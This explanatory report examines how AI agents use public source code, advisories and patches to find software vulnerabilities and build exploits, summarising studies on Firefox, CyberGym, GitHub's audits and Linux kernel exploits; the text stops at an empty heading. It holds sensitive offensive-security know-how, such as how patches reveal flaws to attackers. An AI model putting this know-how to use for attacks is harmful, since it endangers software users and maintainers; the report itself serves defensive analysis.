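# How AI agents could use public software information to find weaknesses and plan attacks

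## What public software information is there, and what can an AI agent do with it?

Much of the world's software has public source code, the text that programmers write and computers turn into working programs. Developers post it on websites where anyone can read and copy it. They also publish manuals, sample settings, notices about security flaws, and fixes for those flaws. Even companies that keep their code private publish manuals, notices and fixes, because customers need them to run the software safely.

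Attackers have always had access to the same material. Their main obstacle was labour, because a large program runs to millions of lines and few people have the expertise to find a security mistake in one. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code runner. Agents can now do much of the reading and testing. How much this helps an attacker depends on which information is public, and on how much more the attacker must do to cause damage after finding a mistake.

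### One flaw, from mistake to fix

In an invented example, a small team writes a program that lets firms show their customers invoices online. The team keeps the code in a public repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes online. A programmer later adds a page for downloading old invoices, and nobody notices that it checks only whether the visitor has logged in, not whether the invoice belongs to them. As a result, any customer can read every other customer's invoices.

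The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, says they can be caused by configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as by coding errors. A well-written program can therefore still be vulnerable because of how someone installed it.

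For now, the missing check is an unknown flaw, or zero-day. The software's makers have not issued a fix because they do not know about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero-day vulnerability", which depend on whether the maker knows about the flaw, whether the public knows about it, or whether a fix exists.

Two years later a researcher spots the problem. She sets up a test copy with two accounts, shows that one can open the other's invoice, and sends the team her steps. This is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. She and the team agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep quiet while the team prepares a fix. An exploit goes further. It is code or a set of inputs that uses the vulnerability, such as a script that copies all the invoices from a firm's live server. But the difference is small. *Securing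 Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, urges researchers to give maintainers a proof of concept because it can save them a lot of time, and warns that it is equally useful to attackers if it gets out before the fix.

The team writes a patch, a code change that fixes the vulnerability, in this case by adding two lines for the missing check. Along with the new version, the team publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the versions affected. The flaw also gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each record has a unique identifier so that different people and machines can reliably refer to the same vulnerability.

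The missing check is now a known flaw, or n-day, which means it is public but still unfixed on some systems. Some firms install the new version that night, and others wait until the following year. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it. This time is dangerous because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see the two added lines and work out what was missing. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and says this makes known flaws in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones.

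### Four families of public information

**Source code and its change history.** Developers publish code so that others can use it, adapt it and find its mistakes. The British government guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* asks departments to publish code by default. It says open code makes reuse easier, avoids duplicate work, reduces reliance on single suppliers and lets outsiders check the work. Programmers need the code of their dependencies, the components their own products are built on. Maintainers need the change history to see when a fault came in and why someone wrote a line the way they did. The history also records past security mistakes. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues tested an Anthropic model on open-source projects and saw it study old fixes, then look for places where the same mistake remained.

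**Vulnerability notices and patches.** Advisories and CVE records exist so that administrators can learn about flaws and repair them. Security teams also use them to decide what to fix first. Similar information is available for closed software. Xiao and colleagues describe how Microsoft posts corrected program files every month, with a short advisory for each flaw. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes disclosure as a balance between letting defenders act and avoiding an increase in attackers' advantage. People in the field still disagree about how much detail a notice should contain and when it should be published.

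**Documentation, configuration files and component lists.** Manuals and sample configuration files explain how to install a program and which settings to choose. Installers and support staff need them to do their work. A component list, or software bill of materials, names the parts inside a product. In security, an organisation with a good list mainly uses it to find out quickly whether it has a component named in a new CVE record, and whether the flaw matters where that component is used. In the documentation for sbom-cve-check, a tool for this job, this check is called a CVE assessment.

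**Information about particular deployments** covers which software an organisation runs, which version it uses and how it is set up. Some of this has to be public, because a website must respond to anyone who connects to it, and customers and business partners need to know where to connect. Some is public by accident. The worst such accident is exposing a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system, because no outsider has a legitimate need for one. The British guidance tells departments never to put credentials in any repository, even a private one, and to keep internal network addresses, administrators' entry points and security thresholds out of public code.

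Deployment information, unlike the rest, is about particular installed copies of a program. CERT/CC calls each copy an instance and distinguishes a vulnerable instance from a vulnerable product. Code, advisories and manuals describe the invoicing program in general, so they do not show whether a particular firm runs it, has patched it, or has switched on the faulty page.

### How an agent works through it

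For years, people used the word "agent" in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions before settling on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a stopping point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent makes plans, handles uncertain outcomes and needs little or no human oversight.

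Applied to software, the loop resembles what a human researcher does. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attempt by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model reads code, forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this as often as necessary, then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and provides a proof of concept. An agent examining the invoicing program might read the code for the download page and notice that it checks for login but not for ownership. It would then try the page on a test copy. If the program blocked the download, the agent would look for the code responsible and revise its hypothesis.

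The test makes the loop useful, because language models also report flaws that do not exist. Some flaws are much easier to confirm than others. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues concentrated on memory-handling errors, which tend to crash the program or set off a detection tool. The invoice flaw is harder to confirm because it causes no crash. The program returns the file as its code instructs, and only someone who understands what invoices are for can tell that it should not have.

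Conventional scanners also struggle here. Many match code against patterns of known mistakes, as VentureBeat, a technology news site, notes of the widely used scanner CodeQL. The faulty page contains no suspicious pattern because its flaw is a missing rule about who owns what. Scanners that compare installed versions with the CVE catalogue would catch the flaw reliably, but only once it has a record there. Fuzzers, which send huge numbers of random inputs to a program to see what breaks, are also of little help when nothing breaks.

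Agents also use scanners and fuzzers, though, so the contrast is easy to overstate. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes agents that build a program, run a fuzzer on it, interpret the output and adjust the next run. CSET also points out that most flaws found in a given year are variants of familiar ones, so skill at recognising patterns helps a language model a great deal. No tool finds every flaw, so an agent that reports nothing has not shown that a program is safe. Rice's theorem, a well-known result in computer science, rules out any general procedure that could decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as never reaching an unsafe state.

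### What gets cheaper

Most attackers and defenders used to be unable to read all the public information about a piece of software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for a total of less than $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the total is a better measure of the cost of finding it, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

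The skill required has also fallen. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the same model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. They were still professional engineers, so the example is better evidence that engineers no longer need security training to do this than that anyone could do it. Access was also limited, because the company had released the model only to selected partners. That limit is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

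AI agents can also examine far more projects than people can. Anthropic regularly tests its models against roughly a thousand open-source projects, more than any team of human experts could reread each time a new model came out. Aniszczyk and colleagues write that an unaided person can no longer match AI's patience, velocity and scalability. Small projects once had some protection because no skilled attacker would spend a month on one, but they lose it when having an agent check the code costs a few dollars. These projects often have volunteer maintainers and no security staff, although the maintainers could run the same check for the same price.

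### Flaw, exploit, attack

Reports about AI and hacking often fail to separate three quite different achievements: finding a flaw in a program, building a working exploit, and successfully attacking an organisation.

Many flaws never become exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in a popular video library that they judged would be hard to exploit, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Modern systems also have defences that hinder exploits without fixing the underlying mistake. But in June 2026 Xiao and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had built exploits giving full control of a Windows test machine, at about $2,000 each. That result supersedes CSET's judgement, made before the models of 2026, that AI could not produce complex exploits without considerable help.

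Even with an exploit that works on a test machine, an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection, all of which take time and resources, according to Xiao and colleagues. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks on computer systems into seven steps, drawing on two standard models of how intrusions unfold. If an attacker used the same script, exploiting the same flaw, to copy invoices from four firms, the results could differ. The first firm patched the flaw last week, so the script fails. The second runs the program on an internal network that the attacker cannot reach. At the third, the script works but sets off an alarm after copying a hundred files. At the fourth, it copies all the invoices.

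Attacks can also do without flaws and exploits altogether. Someone who finds a valid password simply logs in.

### What a piece of information adds

The danger of publishing something is therefore better judged by what it adds to what attackers could already learn than by whether they could use it, since they nearly always could. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* applies similar reasoning to AI itself, and uses the term "marginal risk" for the threats AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. For public information, the comparison is between two attackers who both have a capable agent, only one of whom has the document. The added risk is the difference in how likely they are to succeed, and how soon.

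The British guidance requires the same comparison. A department that wants to keep code closed must write down who the attacker is, "what publication adds", and a realistic path to harm. According to the guidance, source code will usually give attackers only modest extra help, because they can probe a running service or analyse the finished program without it. The guidance also says AI may increase this effect. Critics who want more code closed dispute the size of that increase.

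In the invoice case, the documents differ considerably in how much they add to what an attacker could already do. The source code shortens the search for the missing check, but a curious customer with an account could find it by accident. The patch helps a great deal until firms install it, and hardly at all afterwards. A component list may add nothing for years, until someone publishes an advisory for a component on it. A working administrator's password immediately gives an attacker nearly everything they need, and remains useful until someone changes it.

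These answers change as agents improve, but not all in the same way. Having the source code is less of an advantage if an agent can analyse the compiled program without it. But if an agent can use a vague sentence in an advisory to find the exact place in the code it refers to, that sentence is more useful than it was when its author judged it safe to publish.

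## How well do AI agents find unknown flaws in public code?

AI agents now find thousands of unknown flaws in public code, including some in programs that experts had checked for decades. In 2025 a single discovery was still news. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among the milestones one flaw that a researcher found with OpenAI's o3 model and described on his blog that year. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers. But people still check many of the findings by hand, and a good share turn out to be minor.

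### Why source code helps

Someone who has only a running program can try inputs and watch the results, but an agent with the source code can also read the parts that ordinary use never reaches. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD combined two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in a step that the program should never have been able to reach. Together they let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. Random testing is unlikely to hit on such a combination, but an agent that reads both pieces of code can work out that it is possible. Similarly, a 2003 mistake in the video library became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it for the next 16 years.

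Source code also lets an agent compare similar cases. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at the code-hosting site GitHub, says in the interview *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026) that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies. Mistakes in access control are often inconsistencies, where one page lacks a check that similar pages have. In the invoicing program, the page for current invoices probably checks who owns the file, while the page for old invoices does not. An agent that reads both pages can infer from the first that the second is missing a check.

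The third advantage is that an agent can test a private copy of the program without touching the systems of the firms that run it. Security researchers work this way to avoid harming anyone, but it also lets an attacker do most of the searching without those firms noticing.

### Firefox

The best-documented search is the one that Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, carried out in early 2026. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, explain that Anthropic wanted a harder test because its models had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws. Anthropic first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. The model found a high percentage of them, but it might have read about some of them during training, so Anthropic then asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version.

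The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it by hand, and by the time they had sent it to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, including those Anthropic wasn't sure mattered for security. The model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The model took two weeks to find the 22 that counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

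Even so, the search missed many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla later used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes these flaws as latent, meaning that they were already in the code. The stronger model may not account for the whole difference, since Mozilla may also have searched more widely the second time. Nobody knows how many flaws the later search missed.

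### Counting what Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all of its flaws without human intervention after the first request. The search of the video library cost roughly $10,000. Like the OpenBSD figure, that covers the model's work but not the people who checked the results.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for all its Claude models on a disclosure dashboard. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws as far as Anthropic knew. It had sent most of the reports (3,225) to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

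The 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for all findings, because the firms give priority to those that look most serious. A finding also counts as confirmed if someone else had already reported it, or if attackers can hardly reach the affected code and the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. Only about one in eight reported flaws had led to a fix, partly because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

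Outsiders have been somewhat suspicious of these totals. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

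The complaint about details is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic publishes the records of flaws after their disclosure period ends, because anyone can compare them with the projects' own fixes. For most of the findings, however, outsiders still depend on Anthropic and the firms it hired. On the second point, the Firefox results show only that Mythos did better than an earlier Anthropic model. Models from other companies, including the ones GitHub used, have also found serious flaws.

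### Missing checks and other mistakes of logic

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-handling errors, which a crash can confirm. GitHub's security researchers looked for mistakes more like the missing invoice check. *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, published in March 2026, describes their search of 40 projects with OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models. Most of the projects were web applications with many users. The agent suggested 1,003 possible problems, examined each one again, and kept 139. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 91 to check by hand.

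One flaw the agent found closely resembled the invoice example. In WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, any customer with an account could see the orders of customers who had bought without one, including their names, addresses and phone numbers. The company behind WooCommerce quickly released a fix. GitHub then used the agent to check other shop programs, and in three of them it found similar mistakes that had gone unnoticed for years.

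The agent marked the most suggestions as real in access control, 38 out of 241. It did worst on memory errors, where Anthropic's models did best, making only three suggestions and confirming none. Most of the projects used programming languages that prevent such errors, but GitHub also suspects that its agent was not good at finding them. Results for one kind of flaw therefore do not carry over to another.

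In September 2026 GitHub added a set of phone apps to its tests, using the same agent with instructions written for mobile software (Stubbings, 2026, *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*). Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities*, describes two of the flaws. In a navigation app with more than 10 million downloads, any other app on the phone could secretly change the settings so that an attacker could reconstruct the user's routes. In another app, a single tap on a link could give an attacker lasting access to the user's account.

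Anthropic has since also looked for logic errors. In December 2026 it reported a comparison of four approaches to finding them, which uncovered undisclosed flaws in widely used operating systems and in a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). The results matter because logic errors had seemed likely to escape automated search.

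### Can inexperienced people do it?

Anthropic and GitHub employ experts who know how to set up a search and recognise a good result. Forescout, a security company, studied how far an attacker with only some familiarity with the subject would get. In 2025 it tested 50 models on short exercises. More than half failed to find the flaws, and 93% failed to exploit them. In 2026 it repeated the exercises with eight newer models that could use a terminal and analysis tools by themselves. All eight found the flaws. Four built a working exploit for the easier target, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, also built one for the harder target. An OpenAI model refused to write any exploits.

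The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the 2025 group included weak models sold on criminal forums, while the 2026 group consisted of models that Forescout had picked for their strong results. But some of the improvement also appears between versions of the same product. In 2025 a person had to guide the best models through each exploit, and a year later the models that succeeded did so without help.

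The same models did far worse on real software. Forescout gave them an old version of an open-source networking program in which its own experts had found serious flaws years before. Each model had five attempts, for a total of 40. In five of the 40, the model found a flaw as serious as the task required. In 28, it reported a flaw that did not exist or could not do what the model claimed, and in the other seven it wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find. Kimi K2.5, which had solved every exercise, gave a false report all five times.

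Four of the five successes found the same flaw, which already had a public CVE record. The models' descriptions of it matched that record but contradicted Forescout's own analysis, so the models may have recalled the flaw rather than found it in the code. Only one attempt in 40 found a new flaw, but anyone can make 40 attempts. The new flaw was serious, Forescout's experts had missed it, and it was still in the latest version of the program.

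Forescout's researchers wrote their requests the way they thought a beginner would, but no beginners took part in the test. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models in November 2026 to find a critical flaw within six hours. The flaw, which he reported, was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. One success doesn't show how often others would fail, and an add-on like this has probably had much less expert attention than Firefox.

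### False reports and the work of checking them

Until recently, many maintainers associated AI mainly with bad reports. Mozilla recalls that only months before its work with Mythos Preview, AI-written security reports had a reputation as "unwanted slop". An expert can spend hours disproving a false report that took seconds to produce. The published results show that AI agents now do much better, though how well they do depends heavily on the type of search.

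| Search | Source | Findings checked | Real mistakes | Serious enough to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Ben Asher and colleagues | 112 | 112 | 22 vulnerabilities |
| 40 projects, mostly web applications | GitHub | 91 | 71 | 19 reported |
| One networking program | Forescout | 72 | 2 | 2 reported |
| Over 1,000 open-source projects, to May 2026 | Anthropic | 1,752 | 1,587 | 1,094 high or critical |

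AI agents now report almost no memory errors that don't exist, because they can use a detection tool to discard wrong guesses before reporting them. All 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, although only a fifth were vulnerabilities.

The Forescout row comes from a second experiment on the newest version of the networking program, using a specialised system that starts from the alerts of conventional scanners. The system rejected 66 of the 72 alerts by itself. Another agent then tested the remaining six on a running copy of the program and rejected four. The last two were real, previously unknown flaws. The false alarms here came mostly from the scanners, and the agents were useful for filtering them out.

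Testing helps with other kinds of flaw too. SecurityWeek reports on an academic system for Android apps that flagged 136 possible flaws and then tried to prove each one. It validated 60, and human reviewers found only three of those to be false. With one of the models, the median cost of a validation was $8.94. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) explains that Google released a tool called Mantis in 2026 because ordinary AI scanning, without such tests, still produced too many false and invented flaws.

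Agents have improved less at judging how serious a flaw is. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In Anthropic's larger sample from May, however, reviewers gave a high or critical rating to only 69% of the 1,587 real flaws that the model had rated high or critical. GitHub had the same trouble with phone apps, where the model kept flagging minor problems after Stubbings had told it not to.

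People therefore still do much of the checking, which has become the slowest part of the work. GitHub's researchers review every report before they send it, and Stöckli believes this helps explain why 95% of their reports lead to a fix. In a pilot with Microsoft, GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic says progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

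An attacker has less checking to do than a defender, who has to sort through every reported flaw because any of them might be the dangerous one. The attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore any finding that fails on a test copy. False reports therefore offer less protection than the error rates suggest, particularly for software that an attacker can easily install and test.

### What the source code leaves out

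Some false reports come from missing information that a better reading of the code would not supply, because whether a behaviour is a flaw can depend on what the program is for. Stöckli gives the example of a function that runs commands, which in some software is its whole purpose. It is a vulnerability only if the developers did not intend it, and that vulnerability is exploitable only if an outsider can control the function's input.

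Agents can often work out a program's purpose from its code and manual. In GitHub's tests, the agent noticed that users who only had permission to read a document could also make an editable copy of it. This looked inconsistent, but the agent concluded it was harmless because anyone who can read a text can copy and paste it. The agent struggled more with desktop programs, because many possible flaws in them depend on whether other programs on the same computer can be trusted, which the code doesn't show.

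Protections outside the program cause similar errors. GitHub found that none of its 20 false reports was purely invented. The agent had traced real paths through the code, but in many cases something outside it, such as a web browser safeguard, would have stopped the attack. For one phone app, the model described what looked like a working attack but did not account for the phone's internal storage, which would silently override the attacker's files.

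Sometimes the only way to confirm a reported flaw is to set up the affected software and test it. GitHub's agent once traced an error through several files and reported that a chat program accepted any password for any user. The researchers found this hard to believe. The flaw affected only one way of installing the program, so they had to set up that version and write their own test, which took far longer than reading the report. The test confirmed that the agent was right.

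This limit has shrunk since 2025, mainly because newer models need less guidance. Stöckli says that earlier models needed more instructions for the same task, and that too many instructions can now hold a model back. But an agent that reads better still cannot learn facts that are missing from the material. For example, a firm's private rule about which staff may see which invoices is not in the public code, so an agent cannot tell from the code alone whether the program breaks it.

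### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk faster than the other limits. After the Firefox search, Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits. They made several hundred attempts and spent about $4,000. Two succeeded, but only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage when part of a browser fails. The researchers concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it and that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but they doubted it would last long.

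About a month later, in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times. The attempts were on the same set of flaws, so the model did not find 181 different ways into Firefox. They also targeted the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, without the barriers around it. In a separate case, though, the model combined four flaws in a web browser and got past the barriers as well.

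Anthropic's regular test on about a thousand open-source projects supports the same conclusion. It grades the worst failure a model can cause, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the middle grade once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched programs.

The largest result so far came in November 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the system reproduced 1,724 flaws in all, so it turned more than half of them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded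 in around one attempt in a hundred on Firefox. The two targets differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to the choice of target.

All 948 exploits give full control of a machine to someone who can already run programs on it with limited rights, so an attacker would first need another way in. AI is also finding flaws that provide one. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that a Google analysis found AI-discovered vulnerabilities more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on somebody else's machine from a distance. This may be because people ask agents to look for the worst flaws first, as an attacker would.

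## How much do vulnerability notices and patches give away?

An agent that searches a program without guidance may read all of it without establishing whether it contains a vulnerability. A vulnerability notice confirms that one exists and shows roughly where to look. A patch narrows the search to a few lines. In published tests, AI models succeeded several times as often with this material as without it. But success rates for models that started from a short description ranged from 8% to 87%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

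### How the search gets shorter

Suppose the advisory for the invoicing program lists a flaw that lets customers open each other's old invoices in every version before 3.2. An attacker can ignore the login page and the payment code and go straight to the code for old invoices. They know an ownership check is missing there, so they have a reason to keep looking after a few failures.

In real software, vulnerability notices and patches greatly narrow the search for a flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 fixed flaws from 188 open-source projects. The median program has 387,491 lines of code, while the median description of a flaw has 24 words and the median patch changes seven lines in a single file.

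Developers sometimes also include a test in a patch to make sure that a flaw does not come back, and the test has to try whatever used to trigger the flaw. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Python library whose flaw let an attacker crash programs that used it. The researchers hid the advisory and its proof of concept from their AI system, which then worked out a very similar proof of concept from the test in the patch.

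People compared patched and unpatched programs long before language models existed. Attackers do it routinely, according to Wang and colleagues, and researchers have studied it for decades. It also works on closed-source software, because the compiled files differ where the code differs. Chen and colleagues cite APEG, a 2008 system that used such differences to build exploits automatically. They consider the older tools precise and effective, but say they rarely worked for more than one type of flaw. A language model is more flexible because it can read the advisory, the patch and the surrounding code together.

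Where no such tool existed, experts had to reproduce a known flaw by hand, building a proof of concept from whatever was public. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or about ten hours per flaw.

### One hundred web flaws

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of what each kind of information adds. It tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, on 100 known flaws in web applications, with a working copy of the vulnerable software built for each flaw. The models were asked to write a proof of concept, first from the public description alone and then with more and more help. A flaw counted as solved only if the model produced a working proof of concept in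 all three of its attempts.

| What the model had | GPT-4o | Points added | DeepSeek-R1 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 8% | | 8% | |
| Patch as well | 13% | 5 | 20% | 12 |
| Complete files that the patch changed | 21% | 8 | 34% | 14 |
| Relevant functions from the whole program | 38% | 17 | 54% | 20 |
| Feedback and better prompting | 68% | 30 | 72% | 18 |

In the eight cases where a description was enough, it was unusually precise. Three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five identified the cause, including details such as the faulty component and the input it mishandled, and the programs had no further protections to bypass. Vaguer descriptions gave these two models too little information.

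The patch shows exactly where the mistake was, but it added only 5 points for GPT-4o and 12 for DeepSeek-R1 because an attacker also needs a way to reach the faulty code from outside. The page for old invoices has its own web address, so anyone who knows about the missing check can try it. In many of the 100 programs, however, the faulty code ran only after a visitor had entered through a different page and met several conditions. In more than 80% of the cases where the models failed despite having the patch and the changed files, they lacked information about this route.

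Next, the researchers traced the route by hand and gave the models the code along it. They tried this with whole files and with only the relevant functions, the small named blocks that make up a program. Providing only the functions raised success by 9 to 13 points more than providing whole files. Zhao and colleagues think the surrounding code distracted the models, so more published code is not always more useful to a model that cannot sort through it.

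In the final step, the researchers guided the models through the task in stages, showed them examples, and told them when an attempt failed, but gave them no new facts about the flaw. GPT-4o gained 30 points from this step, half of its total improvement over the description alone. How much a notice gives away therefore depends heavily on the reader's skill.

The points each step adds also depend on the order of the steps. The researchers never tested the patch without the description, or the functions without the patch. Because the kinds of information overlap, the patch would probably have added less if it had come last instead of second.

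### Why these percentages are out of date

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2024 and early 2025, at least a year before the models that searched Firefox. More importantly, they only received and returned text in this study, rather than working as agents. People found the relevant code, ran each proof of concept, judged whether it had worked, and gave some of the feedback in the last step. The researchers spent more than 600 hours building the test systems and more than 121 hours checking results, while using the two models cost about $40 in total.

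A current agent can do most of this by itself. Given only a description of a flaw in an open-source program, it can download the code, compare the versions, trace the route and test its ideas on a private copy. Because the agent can do the later steps in the table as part of its ordinary work, the 8% for a description alone no longer measures how much a description gives away.

Each kind of information probably still helps, but it may now help more or less than it did. A stronger agent may need the patch less, because it can find the mistake from the description. But it may also get more out of a patch than GPT-4o could, because it can work out how to reach the faulty code.

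Even an early agent did much better than 8% when it had the CVE description. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal and web search, and tested it on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) with the description, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

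The 87% figure includes every flaw that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five attempts. Only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. That is still five times the 8% that Zhao and colleagues found, though their rule was much stricter. GPT-4 could also try things on the running software and correct itself. Because it could search the web, the description may have helped partly by leading it to other pages.

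Fang and colleagues also found that, without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description therefore also helped the agent exploit flaws that it could find unaided. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested only 15 flaws and used a model that is several generations old, but it was early evidence that publishing a description could help an agent a great deal.

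### CyberGym's four levels

CyberGym tests the same question on a much larger scale. Agents have to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one, which shows that they have hit the right flaw. Wang and colleagues defined four levels of information:

- **Level 0:** the vulnerable code, with no description of the flaw.
- **Level 1:** the code and a description. This is the standard test.
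- **Level 2:** a crash report as well, which shows where the program fails.
- **Level 3:** the patch and the corrected code as well, as during the patch gap.

An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, so the couple of dozen words added at level 1 more than doubled its success rate. Providing the crash report and the patch raised the rate considerably further.

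These descriptions are more informative than many real notices. Wang and colleagues used a model to help write them from the developers' notes on each fix, and kept only flaws whose notes included at least a rough location and cause. An agent would get less help from a CVE record that mentions only that a program has a security problem.

GPT-5 had the best result in the 2025 study, scoring 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws. That figure is far out of date, since Anthropic's models had nearly solved the benchmark by early 2026. An agent with the source code and a good description of a memory error should now usually be able to reproduce the error.

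The task is still harder when agents have to find the flaw themselves. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026) extended the benchmark so that agents have to find a flaw, prove it and fix it. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects. Agents were good at writing patches but still had trouble finding flaws and writing proofs of concept. The contrast with the near-perfect scores on the original test suggests that notices still help even recent agents, though the comparison is rough because the flaws differ and the models may too.

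A known flaw can also lead an agent to others. While trying to reproduce old flaws, the agents in the 2025 study sometimes crashed the patched versions too. Wang and colleagues investigated and found 18 patches, in 15 projects, that had not fully fixed the original flaw. They also found several unreported flaws that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. A published fix is therefore useful even to an attacker whose targets have all installed it, because it draws attention to code that may still be flawed.

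### What happens when information is missing

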